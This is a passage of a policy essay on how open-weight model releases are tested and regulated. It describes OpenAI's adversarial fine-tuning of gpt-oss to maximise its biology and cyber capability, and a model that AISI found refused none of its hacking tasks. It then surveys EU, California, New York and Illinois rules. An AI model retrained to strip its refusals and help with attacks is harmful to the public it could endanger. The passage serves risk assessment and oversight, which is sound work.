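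A developer that plans to release a model's weights needs to test what someone could do with the model after retraining it, because a model that refuses to help with an attack may help with one once retrained. OpenAI therefore ran a worst-case test before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025. Its researchers acted as attackers and trained the larger model further to make it as capable as they could in biology and cybersecurity. According to the gpt-oss model card, even this version did not reach OpenAI's High capability level in either field. OpenAI also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology, and concluded that other open models were already at or near the same level on most tests.

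The test is a good example for other developers because OpenAI had better training tools than most attackers would. But its result applies to the methods and data available in 2025, and the weights will still be there when better methods and data appear. The comparison with existing open models could also allow a large increase in risk over many releases, if each model may be slightly more dangerous than the last.

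The strongest open-weight models are now much more capable than gpt-oss. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own service for some weeks before publishing the weights in November, and says it cut hacking data first. This order is sensible because a developer can still withdraw a hosted model if early users find something alarming. But AISI published its finding that Kimi matched Mythos 5 and refused none of the tasks only after the weights were out. Moonshot doesn't seem to have published a worst-case test like OpenAI's, so it is hard to say how much more an attacker could get from the model by retraining it.

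Graham's forecast for Mythos Preview was fairly accurate. Kimi, a comparable model that anyone would soon be able to download, appeared about six months after Anthropic's announcement, at the early end of the forecast range. Restricting a closed model gains time, in this case those six months.

### What the law requires

Rules in force or soon to take effect mostly concern what developers do before release. They contain much less about training and almost nothing about which data produces a hazardous skill.

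The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring developers to foresee unintended skills. It is voluntary, but signing it is a recognised way for a developer to show that it meets its duties under the AI Act. The code's safety chapter covers the most capable models and lists cyber offence among the risks that developers must always assess. Signatories must carry out a full assessment before release and lighter tests during development, at trigger points they choose, such as a certain amount of computing power. They must also estimate when they expect to have a model that reaches a higher level of risk than any of their existing models, although they could do this without predicting where an unintended skill will come from.

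The code lists data filtering as one possible safety measure but does not require it. Signatories describe a model's training method and data in a confidential report to the EU's AI Office. The AI Act separately requires a public summary of the training content, which covers synthetic data in broad categories. Neither the report nor the summary requires the developer to work out which data led to a hazardous skill.

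California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the developer assesses catastrophic risks and how it reviews those assessments before deciding to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. The developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a new model. SB 53 doesn't require tests during training, but a developer that promises them in its framework must run them. OpenAI's commitment to protect Critical models during development therefore has some legal force in California.

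SB 53 does not require developers to disclose training data. Another California law, AB 2013, requires them to publish a summary of the datasets used to train a generative AI system, including whether they used synthetic data. A developer could comply without revealing whether its synthetic data contained repair tasks or planted flaws.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and also relies on published safety frameworks. Large developers will have to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 is broadly similar but adds annual independent audits from 2028. Neither law seems to require developers to assess models at particular stages of training or to describe the data behind a hazardous skill. The Illinois auditors could at least check whether a developer ran the tests it promised in its framework.

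Government testers' access to models still depends largely on the developer's consent. After the June dispute, Anthropic promised the US government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security. Yet in September it reportedly left the UK's AISI out of pre-release testing for Mythos 5.1, the first time it had done so, according to Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

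A good reason not to make developers publish everything about their training data is that a detailed account of what makes a model better at hacking would help anyone who wanted to build such a model. Regulators and auditors could read the account in confidence, as the EU's AI Office already does with safety reports. They would learn more from it if developers also had to include the test scores from each stage of training and a list of the security tasks they had left in the data.
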